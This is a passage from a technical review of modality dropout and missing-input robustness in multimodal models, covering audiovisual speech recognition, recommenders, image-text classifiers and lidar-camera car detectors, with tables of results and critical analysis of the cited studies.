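When background voices make "pin" and "tin" hard to tell apart by sound, video can still distinguish them because the lips close only for "pin". In *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, Chang, Braga and colleagues (2023) measured the benefit of video with recognizers trained at Google on 100,000 hours of YouTube video. They tested the recognizers on another 550 hours, adding background voices at several strengths. Noise strength is usually given as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Speech has 100 times the power of the noise at 20 dB, ten times at 10 dB and the same power at 0 dB.

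The table shows word error rates for a conformer (a transformer with added convolution layers) that joins the sound and video features frame by frame.

| Noise | Sound-only recognizer | Audiovisual, video present | Audiovisual, video missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 17.3 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| 20 dB | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| 10 dB | 19.1 | 18.5 | 19.7 |
| 0 dB | 33.5 | 25.0 | 35.5 |

Adding video made no measurable difference in quiet conditions but reduced errors by a quarter at 0 dB. When the video was missing, however, the audiovisual recognizer did worse than the sound-only one at every noise level.

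Both recognizers received only audio, so the gap must come from training. A recognizer that always has video during training can rely on lip movements for some distinctions and never learn to make them as well as it could from sound. Blank frames are also unlike anything in its training data. The increase in errors depends heavily on the architecture. In a conformer that combined the streams by cross-attention, losing the video raised the error rate on clean speech from 19.2 to 98.3 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for an audio-only version.

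### Dropping utterances, frames or either stream

Let an utterance have sound frames *a*ₜ and video frames *v*ₜ, and let *r* be the dropout rate. As Chang and colleagues describe it, Makino and colleagues (2019) made one random draw for the whole utterance, so the video either stayed complete or disappeared:

$$v'_t = (1-m)\,v_t, \qquad m \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(r)$$

Here *m* is 1 with probability *r* and 0 otherwise, and zeros replace the dropped frames. Zhang and colleagues (2019) made a new draw for every frame:

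$$v'_t = (1-m_t)\,v_t, \qquad m_t \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(r)$$

AV-HuBERT (2022), a network that learns from unlabeled video of people talking before anyone trains it on transcripts, can lose either stream but never both:

$$(a', v') = \begin{cases} (a, v) & \text{with probability } 1/2 \\ (a, 0) & \text{with probability } 1/4 \\ (0, v) & \text{with probability } 1/4 \end{cases}$$

Utterance dropout and frame dropout can prepare a network for very different failures, even when they remove the same amount of video on average. At a frame dropout rate of 0.9, the average gap lasts ten frames, or about 0.3 seconds. The chance of losing all 512 frames of a 15-second clip is 0.9⁵¹², or about 4 in 10²⁴, so the network practically never trains on a clip with no video, as it would get from a camera that is switched off.

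Neither of the 2019 methods fully solved the problem, because both recognizers made more errors without video than a sound-only recognizer did. The word error rate of Makino's recognizer rose from 20.5 percent with video to 24.0 percent without it, compared with 21.5 percent for sound alone. For Zhang's recognizer, the error rate was measured on individual speech sounds instead of words, and it rose from 26.2 to 71.8 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for sound alone.

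### A stricter definition of robustness

Earlier papers often called a recognizer robust after a single comparison, such as showing that it did better with video than without. A recognizer can pass that test simply by collapsing when the video disappears. Chang and colleagues require that additional video never hurt, whether it comes during training or at test time. Write *E*(*M*, *T*) for the word error rate of recognizer *M* under test condition *T*. An audiovisual recognizer is robust to a set of conditions if it meets two requirements:

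1. It does at least as well as the same architecture trained on sound alone: *E*(*M*ₐᵥ, *T*) ≤ *E*(*M*ₐ, *T*) for every condition *T*.
2. It does at least as well when it has more video: *E*(*M*ₐᵥ, *T*′) ≤ *E*(*M*ₐᵥ, *T*) whenever *T*′ keeps all the video that *T* keeps and possibly more.

They treat two scores as equal if either lies within the other's 95 percent confidence interval. A clip of *n* frames has 2ⁿ possible patterns of missing video, so they tested six kinds that resemble real faults. The table shows how the conformer from the first table, trained without dropout, performed at 0 dB when half of the video was missing.

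| What is missing | Possible cause | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 25.0 |
| Every second frame | Overloaded computer | 25.9 |
| Half of the frames, at random | Poor connection | 26.6 |
| First half of each clip | Speaker appears late | 29.1 |
| Middle half of each clip | Speaker leaves and returns | 29.5 |
| Second half of each clip | Speaker leaves | 30.0 |
| All video in half of the clips | Camera off | 30.2 |

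Scattered gaps did little harm, presumably because the neighboring frames show nearly the same mouth shape, but a long gap hides entire words. A paper that reports only "50 percent of frames missing" could therefore describe either a trivial fault or a serious one.

### The cascade and the word error rates

Chang and colleagues propose a cascade as an alternative to plain dropout. A sound encoder *A* processes every frame, and a second encoder *V* adds the video only where there is some:

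$$h_t = \begin{cases} A(a_t) & \text{if frame } t \text{ has no video} \\ V(A(a_t),\, v_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If *A* is trained first and then frozen, the cascade without video is exactly a sound-only recognizer and can't do worse than one. Training both encoders together gave lower error rates, though, so the team did that, blanking the video in 75 percent of utterances. For plain utterance dropout, a rate of 50 percent worked best. (The paper gives the probability of keeping the video, so its 0.25 for the cascade is a dropout rate of 0.75.)

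These are the word error rates at 0 dB for three architectures. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a recording step by step.

| Architecture and training | Video complete | Every second frame missing | All video missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conformer**, sound only | 33.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Ordinary audiovisual | 25.0 | 25.9 | 35.5 |
| Utterance dropout | 24.3 | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| Frame dropout | 27.6 | 27.6 | 32.5 |
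| Dropout of either stream | 23.6 | 25.4 | 33.6 |
| Cascade | 26.1 | 28.7 | 31.1 |
| **LSTM**, sound only | 46.4 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Ordinary audiovisual | 30.9 | 37.2 | 51.5 |
| Utterance dropout | 33.4 | 41.8 | 48.1 |
| Cascade | 33.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| **Cross-attention conformer**, sound only | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Ordinary audiovisual | 34.9 | 51.3 | 98.3 |
| Utterance dropout | 33.1 | 68.2 | 45.4 |
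| Cascade | 27.9 | 31.0 | 31.6 |

On the first conformer, utterance dropout removed the penalty for missing video and slightly improved the score with complete video. On the LSTM, it removed only part of that penalty and added 2.5 points to the error rate when the video was complete.

The cross-attention results are the most relevant to attacks. With no video, utterance dropout cut the error rate from 98.3 to 45.4 percent. But with every second frame missing, the rate was 68.2 percent, which was worse than with no video and worse than without dropout on the same input. Even on clean speech, losing three quarters of the frames at random gave an error rate of 47.2 percent, compared with 20.1 percent for losing all of them. The network had trained on complete videos and on blank ones, and it could handle those two cases but not a mixture of them. There is therefore little reason to expect it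 to tolerate an altered video stream.

Similarly, the conformer trained with frame dropout at a rate of 0.9 made fewer errors with an eighth of its video frames missing (26.5) than with none missing (27.6), probably because it had almost never seen complete video in training.

Only the cascade met both requirements in every setting, although plain utterance dropout gave lower error rates on the first conformer when the video was complete. The cascade also requires information about which frames are missing, which a separate face tracker supplied in these experiments. An altered frame still contains a face, so the cascade would process it as usual.

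### When dropout teaches a recognizer to ignore the lips

The LSTM's loss on complete video is one case of a wider problem. Dai, Chen and colleagues investigated it in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames* (2024), using Mandarin conversations among several people, recorded in home television rooms. The microphones and cameras were far from the speakers, and about half of the test speech overlapped with somebody else's.

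The experiments compared five recognizers trained with video dropout rates from 0 to 0.7, each tested with varying amounts of the video missing, from none to all. Recognizers trained with higher dropout rates made more errors when the video was complete or nearly complete, and fewer when most or all of it was missing. Their error curves were also flatter and closer to that of a sound-only recognizer, which is a horizontal line because that recognizer doesn't use video.

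Two further comparisons suggest why. Dai and colleagues scored the audiovisual transcripts against the sound-only recognizer's transcripts instead of the correct ones, and found that the two sets agreed more as the dropout rate rose. They then fed the same complete recordings to both kinds of recognizer and compared their internal features by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This similarity also rose with the dropout rate. They conclude that dropout had pushed the recognizers towards using sound alone, a stream preference created by training that they call dropout-induced modality bias.

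The feature comparison is weaker evidence than the other two. The audiovisual recognizers started from the weights of a trained sound-only recognizer, so a network that changed less during training would also have features more like the sound-only recognizer's. But a smaller change in training wouldn't explain why the whole error curve moved towards the sound-only line.

The next table gives character error rates, averaged over long gaps, regularly spaced gaps and whole missing videos.

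| Recognizer | 0% missing | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Audiovisual, no dropout | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
| Dropout in half of the examples | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 24.46 | 25.64 |
| Dropout in every example | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| With both proposed remedies | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 24.94 |

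When frames were dropped in every training example, the error rate with complete video rose from 21.14 to 23.26. A sound-only recognizer scored 25.13, so this lost about half of the video's benefit. Dropping frames in only half of the examples gave lower error rates under every condition, so it helps to keep many complete examples in training.

Whether dropout is worthwhile depends on how often and in what way the video fails. By these figures, dropout in half of the examples raises the error rate by 0.58 points on clips with complete video and lowers it by 1.01 points on clips with none. If all clips are of these two kinds, dropout lowers the average error rate only when more than about 36 percent have no video. The threshold is much lower if clips often lose a quarter or half of their frames.

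### Where the tradeoff comes from

A small linear model shows the same pattern. It is an illustration, not part of the study. Suppose the answer *z* has variance 1, the video shows it perfectly, and the sound is *z* plus independent noise of variance 1. (Real lips reveal far less than this.) The output is *a* times the sound plus *b* times the video, and training blanks the video at rate *r*. The expected squared error is

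$$(1-r)(1-a-b)^2 + r(1-a)^2 + a^2$$

and the best weights are *a* = *r*/(1 + *r*) and *b* = 1/(1 + *r*).

| Dropout rate | Weight on sound | Weight on video | Error with video | Error without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Sound only | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Like the linear models in the theory section, this model gives the audio the same weight whether or not video is present. Making it robust to missing video requires increasing that weight, which makes it more sensitive to audio noise when video is available. A network that could adjust the weight depending on whether video is present would avoid this tradeoff.

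### Keeping the video in use

Dai and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, like the conditional dropout that Hao and colleagues used for thermal images, relies on a frozen network that has only ever seen complete data:

1. Train an audiovisual recognizer, the teacher, on complete recordings and freeze it.
2. Start a second recognizer, the student, from the same weights.
3. Give the teacher the complete recording and the student a copy with video frames blanked.
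4. Train the student both to transcribe the speech and to keep its internal features close to the teacher's.

The student's loss is

$$0.9\,L_{\text{speech}} + 0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(S_{\text{teacher}},\, S_{\text{student}})$$

where *S* stands for the features after conversion to probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The student can't reduce this second term by ignoring the video. It has to work out what the missing frames would have contributed, using the remaining frames and the sound. Compared with a recognizer that started from the same weights and trained with dropout but no teacher, the error rate fell from 21.53 to 21.11 percent with complete video and from 25.90 to 25.45 with none.

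That last figure was still worse than sound alone, so the second remedy changes the recognizer when the video is missing entirely. The recognizer skips the video branch and turns on small extra weight matrices, called adapters, in the sound branch. This lowered the error rate without video to 24.94 percent, just below the sound-only recognizer's 25.13, and cut the computation by more than two thirds.

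In the same tests, the group's version of the cascade scored 22.54 percent with complete video. With no video it scored 28.15 percent, three points worse than their sound-only recognizer. The cascade's consistent success in the earlier study therefore may not carry over to other data and architectures. Dai and colleagues also found the bias to be milder on LRS2 and LRS3, two collections of good-quality broadcast and lecture video, where dropout behaves more like ordinary data augmentation.

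### Dropping the sound instead

Dropping the sound during training should make a recognizer rely more on the video, if dropping the video makes it rely more on the sound. In the 0 dB table, the conformer trained with either stream sometimes dropped had the lowest error rate with complete video (23.6), but without video it did no better than the sound-only version.

Rouditchenko, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *mWhisper-Flamingo for Multilingual Audio-Visual Noise-Robust Speech Recognition*, separated the two effects more clearly. They added layers to Whisper, an audio-only recognizer, so that it could also use lip features, then varied which streams it received in training. The table shows word error rates in babble noise at 0 dB. Both streams were present in the test except in the first row. The last column averages Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese.

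| Training inputs | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, sound only | 16.2 | 44.4 |
| Both streams always | 16.0 | 44.6 |
| Both half of the time, sound alone half | 16.0 | 44.6 |
| Both half of the time, video alone half | 8.0 | 36.6 |
| Both half, sound alone a quarter, video alone a quarter | 8.4 | 37.7 |

Without dropout, adding video to Whisper barely helped. Whisper could already transcribe from sound, so training did little to make the new layers use the video. Dropping the sound during training halved the errors in English, while dropping the video made no difference. UniBEV's training schedules gave a similar result with cameras and lidar. Rouditchenko and colleagues did not test with the video missing, so their results can't show how dropping the sound during training affects accuracy when a camera fails.

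### Recognizers built on large language models

Newer recognizers pass sound and lip features to a large language model, which writes the transcript. Cappellazzo and colleagues examined three of these in 2026, all based on Meta's Llama 3.2, along with three of the older kind. They used Shapley values to estimate how much each input feature affected the probability of each piece of text, then calculated the sound's share of the total effect.

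On LRS2, sound accounted for 65 percent of the influence in Llama-AVSR on clean speech and 46 percent at −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech. For Omni-AVSR, the shares were 60 and 43 percent. The researchers had expected the video to dominate much more in such noise. Auto-AVSR, one of the older recognizers, stayed near 56 percent at all noise levels. The researchers attribute this to its fusion layer, which applies the same learned weights however noisy the sound is, much as the linear model above does.

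These shares need careful interpretation because they count any influence on the output, including influence towards the wrong word. They do show that recognizers built on language models still rely more on sound than on video. The study did not train the same recognizer at different dropout rates, so it is still unclear whether the tradeoff persists too.

Omni-AVSR was trained on lip-reading alone as well as on video and sound together, and it coped better without sound than the other two Llama-based recognizers. Even so, it relied comparatively heavily on sound on LRS3 when both streams were present.

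### What this implies for attacks

None of these experiments attacked a recognizer, so the effect of video dropout on robustness to attack has to be inferred. If heavy video dropout makes a recognizer ignore the video, the recognizer will score well both under video attacks and with the video missing, because neither affects its output. In the linear model, raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.7 reduces the effect on the output of a change of size ε in the video from ε to 0.59ε, but increases the effect of a same-sized change in the sound from 0 to 0.41ε.

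The closest evidence comes from a noise test by Dai and colleagues, who added a kind of babble that was absent from their recognizers' training data. At 0 dB, the recognizer trained with dropout in every example had a character error rate of 29.4 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for the one that used both remedies. At −5 dB the rates were 63.8 and 55.7 percent, so the gap had tripled. Relying on sound added the most errors when the sound was worst, and an attacker who chose the disturbance could presumably cause more errors than babble does.

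A test of video attacks should therefore include a sound-only recognizer and noisy speech. If an audiovisual recognizer withstands the attack but does no better in noise than the sound-only one, it has probably stopped using the video. Training that makes a recognizer use the video again may also make it vulnerable again. Rouditchenko and colleagues' recognizer gained almost nothing from seeing the lips before they began dropping the sound in training, so an attacker could probably have done little by altering the video. Once seeing the lips halved the recognizer's errors in English, an attacker had much more scope to cause errors that way.

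## When dropping streams helps classifiers and recommenders, and when it does not

Driving detectors and speech recognizers mostly benefited from modality dropout, though they did somewhat worse when all inputs were present. Results in other applications are more mixed. Dropping streams in training nearly tripled the share of accuracy that one product recommender kept when almost all of its pictures and text were missing. But a food classifier trained with most of its text missing did far worse than one trained only on pictures. The outcome depends mainly on how much useful information the remaining streams carry and whether the network has learned to use each of them alone. It also depends on how the network combines its streams and whether the gaps in training resemble those in use.

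### Recommenders without pictures or text

In *Sequential Modality Dropout for Robust Multi-Modal Sequential Recommendation*, Yang and Zhang (2026) studied systems that predict a shopper's next product from up to ten earlier ones. The simplest, MM-SASRec, represents each product as the sum of a picture vector, a text vector and a vector learned for its ID number. In the four Amazon product categories they used, 26 to 41 percent of products had no picture.

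During training, MM-SASRec's picture inputs were zeroed across a shopper's whole history with probability 0.3, and its text inputs were zeroed independently with the same probability. The ID vectors were never dropped, so the model always received at least one input.

The table shows results for scientific products when every product loses its text. The score is the percentage of shoppers whose next product was among the system's top ten suggestions.

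| Recommender | Complete: ordinary / dropout | No text: ordinary / dropout | Retention: ordinary / dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| IISAN | 6.43 / 6.15 | 1.13 / 3.44 | 18% / 56% |
| MM-SASRec | 6.18 / 6.31 | 2.45 / 5.22 | 40% / 83% |
| MISSRec | 13.53 / 13.27 | 5.80 / 9.31 | 43% / 70% |
| fMRLRec | 4.83 / 4.79 | 4.54 / 4.75 | 94% / 99% |

Modality dropout helped least where the recommender already tolerated a missing input. MM-SASRec also improved in the other three categories (instruments, arts and office products), and its text retention across all four categories rose from 40–73 percent to 79–97 percent.

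Eleven of the 16 combinations of recommender and category improved. Accuracy with complete inputs rose by 0.8 percent on average, but the change ranged from a loss of 4.4 percent to a gain of 6.5 percent. Yang and Zhang left out the full table for lack of space, so there are no figures for the five combinations that didn't improve. Those figures would have been the most useful for finding out when the method fails.

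In a separate test of MM-SASRec on scientific products, each product could lose its picture and its text independently, each with a probability of up to 0.95. At 0.95, the recommender trained with modality dropout kept 61 percent of its accuracy, or about 3.8 successes per 100 shoppers. Without dropout, it kept 22 percent, or about 1.4 successes per 100 shoppers.

Retention can be a misleading measure of quality. fMRLRec had the highest retention in the table, but MISSRec without text made nearly twice as many successful recommendations. In another test, on beauty products, Yang and Zhang trained MM-SASRec's picture and text features to predict each other, which raised text retention from 90 to 98 percent. But the score without text fell from 0.57 to 0.51, and retention rose only because the score with complete inputs fell further, from 0.63 to 0.52.

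### Training each stream separately first

If the remaining stream limits what a network can do, the network should extract everything that stream has to offer. Li and colleagues designed their method, UME-MMA, to do this:

1. Train a separate classifier on each stream.
2. Join the classifiers by averaging their outputs.
3. Train the joined network further, dropping each stream with probability 0.3 but never both at once. Zeros replace a dropped picture or sound, and a blank space replaces dropped text.

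The third step is necessary because a blank stream still produces an output. That output is the same every time, so it favors certain classes regardless of what the other stream contains. Further training can make the output neutral between classes.

The next table shows accuracy when one stream is missing, using each part of the method alone and both parts together. AVE has videos of 28 kinds of event, Kinetics-Sound has videos of 32 kinds of action, and AV-MNIST has written and spoken digits.

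| Data and remaining stream | Ordinary joint training | Dropping only | Separate training only | Both | Classifier for that stream alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVE, sound | 13.1 | 23.8 | 18.9 | 36.3 | 35.2 |
| AVE, video | 63.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 72.1 | 73.3 |
| Kinetics-Sound, sound | 17.1 | 20.1 | 21.9 | 27.3 | 26.8 |
| Kinetics-Sound, video | 57.5 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| AV-MNIST, sound | 66.8 | 95.2 | 23.9 | 95.2 | 95.8 |
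| AV-MNIST, image | 17.1 | 95.1 | 90.0 | 97.2 | 97.3 |
| AVE with large pretrained encoders, sound | 63.9 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 85.6 |
| AVE with large pretrained encoders, video | 84.1 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 |

The full method came within about a point of the single-stream classifier in every row, or slightly beat it. Dropping alone was enough for the digits, which are easy to learn. On AVE with small encoders, dropping alone closed only about half of the gap for sound, probably because the sound encoder had learned too little during joint training. With large pretrained encoders, which start with good features, it closed most of that gap.

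Freezing the encoders in the third step and training only the final layer worked almost as well, with 35.7 percent on AVE's sound and 72.5 percent on its video. Most of that step's benefit therefore comes from correcting how the outputs combine. With small encoders, it did not reduce accuracy on complete inputs, and accuracy on AVE rose from 77.5 to 79.8 percent.

The dropout rate mattered less. With large encoders, raising it from 0 to 0.3 improved accuracy on AVE with sound alone from 85.1 to 86.9 percent, a difference of about seven test clips. Accuracy on complete inputs stayed near 95 percent up to a rate of 0.4 and fell to 93.4 percent at 0.5. If training never drops both streams at once, a rate of 0.5 per stream leaves no complete examples.

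Li and colleagues also tried adding a "missing" class to each classifier, so that the network could ignore a stream it recognized as blank. This worked well on the digits. On AVE, accuracy was only 23.8 percent from sound alone and fell to 70.6 percent on complete inputs.

Better encoders can matter more than the method for handling missing inputs. On a film-genre task where only 10 percent of the training films had text, UME-MMA with an older image encoder scored an F1 of 45.3, lower than the 49.5 scored by SMIL, a method that reconstructs missing features. With a large pretrained image encoder, UME-MMA scored 60.1.

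### A food classifier that got worse

In *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) tested ViLT, a transformer that processes image patches and words together in one sequence. The tasks were to name a film's genres, identify a dish from 101 kinds (the Food-101 dataset) and detect hateful memes. Every test case had an image, but only 30 percent had text, except in the last row, where the model was trained and tested without text.

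| Training | Films (F1) | Dishes (accuracy) | Memes (AUROC × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pairs | 31.2 | 65.9 | 60.2 |
| Text present in 30% of cases | 40.4 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Separate losses for each combination | 46.6 | 77.5 | 61.2 |
| Pictures alone | 35.0 | 71.5 | 56.3 |

(The paper labels the scores in the first row "image only" in one comparison, but elsewhere gives the same three numbers for a model trained on complete pairs. Its actual score for dishes from pictures alone is 71.5, which makes the 44.3 look even worse.)

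Missing information can't explain the poor result for dishes. ViLT scored 91.9 when trained and tested on complete pairs. Using that model for the 30 percent of cases with text and the picture-only model for the rest would score 0.3 × 91.9 + 0.7 × 71.5 = 77.6. If the failed classifier also correctly labeled 91.9 percent of the cases with text, it correctly labeled only about 24 percent of the others.

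The experiment differs from ordinary modality dropout in ways that probably made the result worse. Text was missing from 70 percent of the training cases, far more than the usual dropout rate. If the same cases lacked text throughout training, the network also never trained on most of the text, whereas modality dropout draws new masks, so the network eventually trains on all of it. The same training helped with films, so the failure isn't general, and the evidence for it is a single reported score.

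The third row shows Ma and colleagues' own method. It gives the transformer three outputs, one for pictures, one for text and one for both, and adds up their losses. Attention masks keep each output from using the wrong stream. On dishes, the method scored 77.5, nearly matching the 77.6 of the hypothetical two-model system. With text in only 10 percent of cases, it scored 73.3, while the hypothetical system would score 73.5. On the film task with 10 percent of the text, removing the masks lowered F1 from 37.3 to 23.0.

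The best layer for combining the streams depended on the task. For the model trained on complete pairs, combining them in the last layer instead of the first raised the score for dishes from 65.9 to 69.1 but lowered it for memes from 60.2 to 57.8. The meme dataset was built to include examples that need both picture and text. On it, ViLT scored 70.2 with both, 58.3 with text alone and 56.3 with pictures alone, where guessing scores 50. Most of the useful information in the memes is synergy between picture and text, so it is lost when either stream is missing.

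### Why joint training can weaken a single stream

The text-and-image models that Sui and colleagues tested did worse without the image than models trained on text alone. The largest drop was on SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is true of an image. A cross-attention model scored an F1 of 86.6 with both streams and 66.4 without the image, while a text-only model scored 81.9. If both answers are equally common, always answering "yes" would score 66.7, about the same as the cross-attention model without the image.

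The angles that tracked such losses, described in the theory section, come from splitting a layer's weight matrix into its main components:

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The first *k* columns of *V* are the input directions to which the layer responds most strongly. Comparing these directions in the text-and-image model (TI) and the text-only model (T) gives *k* angles:

$$\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i\left(V_{TI}^\top V_T\right)$$

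where σᵢ is the *i*-th singular value. In the SNLI-VE model, the average angle was 16 degrees in a cross-attention layer but only 2 degrees in the final classifier. Joint training had apparently tuned the fusion layer to features that it reads well only when the picture is there.

Turning these directions three quarters of the way back towards the text-only model raised the SNLI-VE score when the picture was missing from 66.4 to 74.4, closing about half the gap to the text-only model's score.

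However, the rotation may not be the whole explanation. Sui and colleagues also tried blending the directions along a straight line instead of rotating them, and that reached only 66.8. By their own formulas, the two edits are nearly identical when the directions differ by 16 degrees, with one turning by 12.00 degrees and the other by 12.02. Even for much larger angles, the edits never differ by more than about 4 degrees. The angle is a good warning sign, but it is hard to see how it could explain such different results.

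Sui and colleagues found stronger evidence by retraining three models on both complete image-text pairs and text alone. At every training step, they added half the text-only loss to the loss for complete pairs.

| Model | No picture, ordinary | No picture, retrained | Text-only model | Both streams: ordinary / retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 66.4 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 86.6 / 85.7 |
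| CLIP with averaged features | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.5 | 76.6 / 75.2 |
| BLIP-2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 81.7 / 81.2 |

The retrained models recovered between 64 and 91 percent of the avoidable loss and scored about a point lower when both streams were present. But these high scores partly reflect the dataset. A sentence alone shouldn't reveal whether it is true of an unseen picture, so a text-only score of 82 suggests that the wording often gives away the answer.

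On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, Sui and colleagues tested a network that had never trained on blanks. Replacing the pictures with a placeholder lowered its accuracy about as much as shuffling them among the questions. Accuracy was 50.8 percent with the right pictures, 38.9 percent with the placeholder and 39.9 percent with shuffled pictures. A text-only model scored 47.2 percent.

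### When the missing streams had little to add

Complex methods for handling missing data don't reliably improve on simple ones. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, reimplemented 19 published methods and tested them on nine datasets with the same encoders and consistent tuning. Their simple baseline has one encoder per stream and a transformer that leaves missing streams out of its attention. They chose each example's missing streams before training and kept them fixed.

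They compared the baseline with three methods for missing data. IMDer generates the missing features with a diffusion model, MMP predicts them from the other streams, and ShaSpec separates features that the streams share from those specific to each. On hospital records with laboratory tests, chest X-rays and heart recordings, none reliably beat the baseline as more streams went missing. IMDer did better than the baseline on another hospital dataset, with an AUROC of 0.690 compared with 0.660, but worse on Chinese emotion videos, with 45 percent accuracy compared with 51 percent. IMDer also took 203 seconds for each pass through the first hospital dataset, compared with 15 for the baseline.

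Rheude and colleagues tested only late fusion, which they define as any method with a separate encoder for each stream, and they started the tuning from settings that suited their baseline. The first hospital dataset is also a weak test of missing-data methods, because it can't show how well a method replaces a lost heart recording if the recording had nothing to add. X-rays alone had an AUROC of 0.645 there, all three streams together 0.643, and heart recordings alone 0.496, no better than guessing.

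A similar problem affects a lung cancer study, *A Contrastive Variational AutoEncoder for NSCLC Survival Prediction with Missing Modalities* (Zanitti, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026). The researchers predicted survival from clinical records, tissue images, gene activity and DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA). They always kept the clinical records and dropped the other streams at rates from 0 to 0.9. Their score is the share of patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

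In a group of 475 patients, raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9 improved the score from 0.658 to 0.673. Zanitti and colleagues suggest that heavy masking taught the model features that don't depend on any one stream. But it may simply have taught the model to ignore three streams that weren't helping. At a rate of 0.9, about 73 percent of complete records lose everything except the clinical data (0.9³), and a model that used only clinical data scored 0.669. The gain was also smaller than the variation between runs, as with ShapKO's cancer predictions, and it was marginal in a second group of 446 patients.

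### Scattered gaps and whole missing streams

During training, Yang and Zhang dropped text or pictures from a shopper's whole history because real catalogs tend to lose data in blocks, for example when an image server fails. Their most extreme test instead removed data from each product independently. Much of the test data still resembled the training data, because when 95 percent of products lack text, about 60 percent of ten-product histories contain no text at all (0.95¹⁰).

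Their results at a missing rate of 70 percent are better evidence that the training carries over to scattered gaps, because only about 3 percent of ten-product histories then have no text. On arts and office products, MM-SASRec kept 71 to 78 percent of its accuracy with dropout and 46 to 53 percent without. In contrast, the cross-attention speech recognizer in Chang and colleagues' experiments coped with complete or blank video but failed when every second frame was missing. This may be because the two networks combine streams differently. MM-SASRec adds each product's vectors together, so a missing one contributes nothing and leaves the others unchanged, while cross-attention lets blank frames affect how the network processes the sound. Yang and Zhang didn't try dropping data product by product in training, so it isn't known whether a closer match would have worked better.

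## Experiments with random noise on one stream

Random noise falls between a missing stream and an attacked one. Like an attacked stream, a noisy stream is present and partly wrong, but no attacker chose its errors. For most ways of combining streams, training with noise in one stream at a time seems to prepare a network best for this. Training on missing streams is an unreliable substitute, and a network can do worse with a damaged stream than with that stream missing.

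### Three ways to train a detector on noise

Kim and Ghosh followed their linear analysis with experiments on AVOD, an open-source detector that combines a camera image with a bird's-eye view of the lidar points. They trained it to find cars on 3,712 frames from KITTI and tested it on another 3,769.

The experiments corrupted the sensor data in two ways. The first added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 191 gray levels for each pixel value (on a scale of 0 to 255) and 15 centimeters for each coordinate of a lidar point. Averaging over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels reduces the camera noise to about 19 gray levels, so a car-sized shape can remain visible. The second, thinning, kept only 16 of the lidar's 64 lasers and blacked out three of every four lines in the image.

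All three training procedures alternate between clean and damaged batches. They differ in how they damage a batch:

- **TrainASN** damages both sensors at once.
- **TrainSSNAlt** damages one sensor, and switches to the other for the next damaged batch.
- **TrainSSN** makes two copies of the batch, one with a damaged camera and one with damaged lidar. It computes the loss on each and updates the weights using only the copy with the higher loss.

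TrainSSN therefore directly minimizes the larger of the two single-source losses. It needs an extra pass through the network for each sensor, which TrainSSNAlt avoids.

Kim and Ghosh measured each detector's average precision with only the camera damaged and with only the lidar damaged, then reported the worse score and the difference between the two. These are the results for 3D boxes around "easy" cars, KITTI's least demanding category, when AVOD averages its camera and lidar features.

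| Training | Clean data | Worse single-source score | Gap between sources | Noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 76.41 | 47.41 | 26.70 | 28.08 |
| TrainASN | 75.96 | 61.53 | 14.48 | 61.26 |
| TrainSSN | 76.28 | 71.65 | 3.71 | 69.33 |
| TrainSSNAlt | 77.46 | 71.66 | 5.55 | 71.63 |

Training with noise in one source at a time raised the worse score by 24 points, while training with noise in both (TrainASN) raised it by 14. The first method also worked better when both sensors were noisy, even though TrainASN trains for that condition.

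When only one sensor was noisy, the TrainASN detector's score in the worse case was about the same as when both were. It apparently gained nothing from the clean sensor, perhaps because it had never trained on a clean sensor paired with a noisy one. The effect was clearer when Kim and Ghosh froze the early layers and used TrainASN only on the later ones. That detector scored 68.58 with both sensors noisy but as low as 52.72 with only one noisy. The cross-attention speech recognizer had a similar problem with partly missing video.

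### Changing the fusion layer

Averaging pairs the first channel of the camera features with the first channel of the lidar features, the second with the second, and so on. This makes sense only if paired channels mean the same thing. Kim and Ghosh replaced it with a "latent ensemble layer", which learns which channels to mix. It stacks the channels *z*ₖ from both sensors and computes each output channel *j* as

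$$\hat z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^{(j)} z_k\Big)$$

It applies the same weights at every position in the image or map. A penalty on the weights' absolute values pushes many of them towards zero, so each output channel depends on only a few inputs. A channel that only one sensor can supply may therefore pass through without being averaged with unrelated channels.

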